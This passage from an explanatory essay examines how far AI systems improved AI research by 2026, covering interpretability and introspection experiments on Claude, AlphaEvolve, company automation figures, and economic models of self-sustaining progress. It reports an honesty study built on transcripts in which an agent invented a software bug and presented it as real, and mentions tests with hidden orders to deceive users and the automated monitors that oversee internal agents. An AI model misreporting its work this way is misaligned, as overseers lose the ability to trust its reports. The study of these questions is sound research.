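Written working memory is an example. Claude Opus 4.5 can solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, and the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 appearing in successive layers. But the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space patterns did much less damage to school maths when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. A stronger model may do more steps internally, but it will still have to write some down if the problem is long enough.

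A frozen model also needs an external store to remember anything from one task to the next. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, an editable memory helped the stronger of two models more than the weaker one, so the results give no sign that memory matters less as models improve. However, the experiments compared an editable memory with a fixed scaffold, not with having no memory.

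How much a checking module helps depends on where its information comes from. On the same researchers' command-line tasks, revising earlier attempts was the best method when the models could see test results, but it barely beat a single attempt when they couldn't. A checking module may therefore add little if it only asks the model to think again, but it can add a great deal if it runs the program and reports what happened.

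This is consistent with Sutton's argument. Better models can take over planning steps that people once wrote into scaffolds, but they can't deduce the result of a test that nobody has run.

### Can a model read its own structure?

A seed AI would need to know its own design well enough to improve it. Language models have some access to their internal states, and Gurnee and colleagues tested how much. They told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, then added a J-space pattern, such as the one for "lightning", while Claude read the question. In most trials, Claude named the right concept when asked what it had detected, without having said the word earlier in its reply.

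The model's reports depend on identifiable parts of the network. In one version of the experiment, disabling the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best carry J-space patterns reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did no harm.

The model also has some control over these patterns. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven" as it copied. The model was worse at ignoring a concept when told to, because the instruction made the concept more active than if nobody had mentioned it. After some of these failures, the word "damn" appeared in the readout.

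In Yudkowsky's terms, the model has at least a sensory connection to some of its own states, since its reports correspond to them. Its ability to call up a concept on request goes a little beyond a sensory connection. But these states are the current contents of its processing, and redesign requires knowledge of the mechanisms that produce them.

The model doesn't have access to most of that machinery. For example, Claude tracks the length of each line of text to break lines at the right place, but the number doesn't appear in the J-space while it does so. If someone asks for the length, the number appears there and the model can report it. The model can therefore gain access to some hidden information when a task requires it, but that doesn't mean it can explain the calculation. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier research in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers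 had little to do with the method it had used.

Outside tools have a similar limit. Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables in a network and finding the algorithms that compute them, and the J-lens mostly finds variables. It can show that "spider" is active before the model answers "8", but not which weights turned "spins webs" into "spider". To correct a mistake in that step, someone would still have to find those weights and predict what else they affect. The J-lens also misses concepts that have no single-word name, and some of its readouts make no sense to the researchers.

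Partial knowledge can still guide an improvement. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same patterns to think and to produce text, training it to produce certain text could change how it thinks. They interrupted transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work with a request to reflect, and trained the model on reflections that applied ethical principles. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and had it write a progress report without asking it to reflect. On a scale from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the invented bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

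Suppressing 176 ethics-related patterns in the J-space raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The training had apparently worked through the part of the network it targeted. On a second test, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive users, suppressing such patterns reversed only part of the gain.

This is the kind of targeted change that advocates of designed architectures wanted, made in a network that nobody had divided into parts. But people discovered the structure, chose the change and ran the training. SelfWrite left more of this to the model, though its results don't show how much it helped for the model to inspect itself. A clearer test would be to give a model its own J-lens readouts, ask it to design the training, and compare the result with what it could design without them.

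## How much of the work of improving AI does AI now do?

Much of the improvement in the strongest AI systems comes from research that people direct, like the work that made Claude Haiku more honest. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how researchers usually design a possible improvement, write tests to measure its effect, build software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the ideas that work to a major training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic improvements between 2019 and 2026 together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700.

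AI models now do some AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. The claim is hard to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

### Recursive improvement without a self-rewriting program

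Sol worked on a model other than itself, and people directed the project. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, argued that recursive improvement would take this form.

Drexler's argument starts from the fact that AI research consists of tasks, which AI can take over one at a time. Each task it takes over can speed up AI development, and better AI can then take over more tasks. The process becomes more recursive as people do less of the work, but no program ever has to rewrite itself.

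In Drexler's model, one system might choose training data for another while a third looks for bugs. Unlike Yudkowsky's Aisa, these systems don't need models of themselves. Drexler also expected self-rewriting agents to become less useful as they became easier to build. By then, he argued, the research process would probably have produced superintelligent-level abilities without them.

Drexler's model describes the AI companies of 2026 better than the seed AI model does, because the improvement takes place across a whole organisation. But Drexler stressed that research could run on many specialised tools, with agents as just one of the products, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI use general-purpose agents for a wide range of research tasks.

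### How AlphaEvolve speeds up training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, automates one kind of research task. It searches for better versions of a program as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that can score any version automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its archive and shows them, with their scores, to a language model from Google's Gemini family.
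3. The model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it. Promising versions join the archive and can appear in later prompts.

AlphaEvolve resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that it edits other programs instead of its own code. One of those programs, used in training Gemini, controlled how a chip divides large tables of numbers into blocks before multiplying them. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's version made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

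Gemini had therefore helped to shorten the training of its successors. But faster training doesn't make a model better at proposing code unless the developer uses the saved time for more training or research. The gain was also small because the operation took up little of the training time. An operation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of total training time, the operation had taken up about 5% of it, so even eliminating the operation would have saved only about 5%.

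AlphaEvolve also depends on the evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues group it with other systems that work on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as making a small model train faster. A program can time a calculation, but it can't easily assess whether a research question is worth asking.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published broader measures of how much research their models do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

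In September 2026, Anthropic added a prototype index of research automation. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

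By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. The figure was under 1% in February, according to Mint, and 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate the work.

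OpenAI says that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI gives several figures for how its research organisation uses agents:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
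| Agent running time, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday |
| Typical use, mid-August 2026 | More than $600 of computing a day for the median researcher, at the prices OpenAI charges customers |
| Human help on successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | At least one intervention in over half of them |
| High-level planning | A minimal share of the text that agents produce |

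The 3.1 workdays measure how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure reflects how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure for interventions is more informative, because it shows that agents often need help even on tasks they complete. But OpenAI used another AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

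All these figures are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Both companies also sell the models they are measuring, though they do report some results that make the models look less capable, such as how often people intervene.

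### Why 26% of the work is not 26% of the time

Suppose that the tasks Claude leads used to take up 26% of all research time, and that Claude now does them instantly. The other 74% takes as long as before, so the research goes at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. If Claude did those tasks five times as fast instead, the overall speed would be 1 ÷ (0.74 + 0.26 ÷ 5), or about 1.26 times the original. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. To double the speed of research, AI would have to save half of all the time it takes.

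This calculation treats a share of the work as a share of the time, but Anthropic's index is based on records of work, not timesheets. The two shares can differ because a task that Claude leads still takes time, both for the agent to run and for a person to supervise it. Claude may also do work that nobody would have done otherwise. If it writes a hundred extra tests because they now take little effort, its share of the work rises, but no researcher saves time. And if a team is waiting for a long training run, faster coding may not bring the result any sooner.

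The limit of 1.35 applies only to the speedup from work Claude leads, so AI's total effect on research speed could be larger. Claude also collaborates on roughly another 64% of the work. If it made that part 1.5 times as fast, and did the work it leads instantly, research as a whole would go about 1.9 times as fast.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimates that AI has made its research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Research speed would be expected to rise less than code output, both because writing code is only part of research (Amdahl's law) and because more lines of code don't necessarily do more.

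Some of the remaining time goes to human checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Drexler argued that oversight needn't slow the process, because people can guide and monitor it from outside the main loop. Anthropic already does some of its monitoring this way. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked each action before it happened, usually within seconds. Mint reports that a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. This is much faster than having people read everything, but its safety depends on whether the automated monitors pass on the transcripts that people most need to see.

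### Can agents answer an open research question?

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that no program can score automatically. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper, and one of its authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The answers weren't online or in the agent's training data, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

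One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credits for experiments.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the scaffold but gave no other technical help. Before the test, 9 of the 11 study collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

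Neither agent made much progress on its research question. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on unfamiliar data scored 1, and the reviewers rejected both. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued in its paper that the kind of detector it was looking for offered no advantage. Its reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

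The agents could also ask an AI reviewer for feedback on their drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later described. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, even though both agents had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on unfamiliar data with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's scaffold. This agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes. It also used up its budget in just over two days, mainly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. The failures therefore don't seem to be specific to one model or scaffold.

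Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews, and the logs from one of the two projects, so that others can check their judgment. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and more capable models have since come out.

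These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern, because OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction. In the test, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to give up on an idea. It's unclear how much this kind of judgment matters for improving the leading models. If most gains come from small, measurable improvements, AI could speed up progress a great deal without being able to write a good conference paper.

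### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Even if AI could do all the research, progress might not keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, point out that Good's intelligence explosion may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last. They ask whether better AI could make progress accelerate with no growth in staff or computing power. In their model, it could if:

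return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of algorithms on ability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

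They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. They calculate that each point must increase research effort by at least 15% for one efficiency gain to lead to another at least as large. At 15%, a 1% gain in efficiency would increase research effort by 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%, which is enough to produce another 1% gain. With a smaller effect, each gain leads to a smaller one.

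Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

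The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Anthropic believes its research is less than twice as fast, which also suggests a smaller effect on research as a whole. However, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

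The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is too uncertain to settle whether the feedback is already self-sustaining, and is useful mainly because it identifies what companies would need to measure.

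The effect could also weaken as other parts of the process limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the computing in training. If AI nearly eliminates the computing one of them needs, the total falls only by about half. Further work on that process then achieves almost nothing until someone improves the other, so the "growth spurt" ends. Experiments could limit research in the same way, because more AI researchers may add little if they all have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

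Progress could also accelerate on tasks with automatic checks, such as coding and mathematics, while remaining slow on work that is harder to judge. But more capable models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing and data. The 15% figure leaves out this effect, which could strengthen the feedback enough to keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not.

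### Where 2026 falls on Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky distinguishes his epochs by who supplies the improvements that drive progress. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be in the third epoch, where AI does a significant share of the work but almost all the progress comes from people's ideas. Their models write code and carry out well-defined studies, while people choose the questions and decide which results matter.

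Some evidence supports the fourth epoch, where AI makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as people but people do it better or have more working time. OpenAI's agents already run for longer in total than its researchers work. AlphaEvolve found an improvement of a kind that engineers also look for. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If those results hold across most research, the fourth epoch would be the better description. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested repeatedly made poor decisions over a whole project.

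The second epoch, where the AI's improvements are too few to speed up the work noticeably, seems too low for laboratories where models write most of the code and complete tasks that would take a person hours or days. A sceptic could still argue for it, because the main evidence of faster research comes from the companies themselves, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. OpenAI's researchers run more experiments than before, but they also have more computing power.

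Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish a figure that would help to settle this, the share of technical advances that AI produced.
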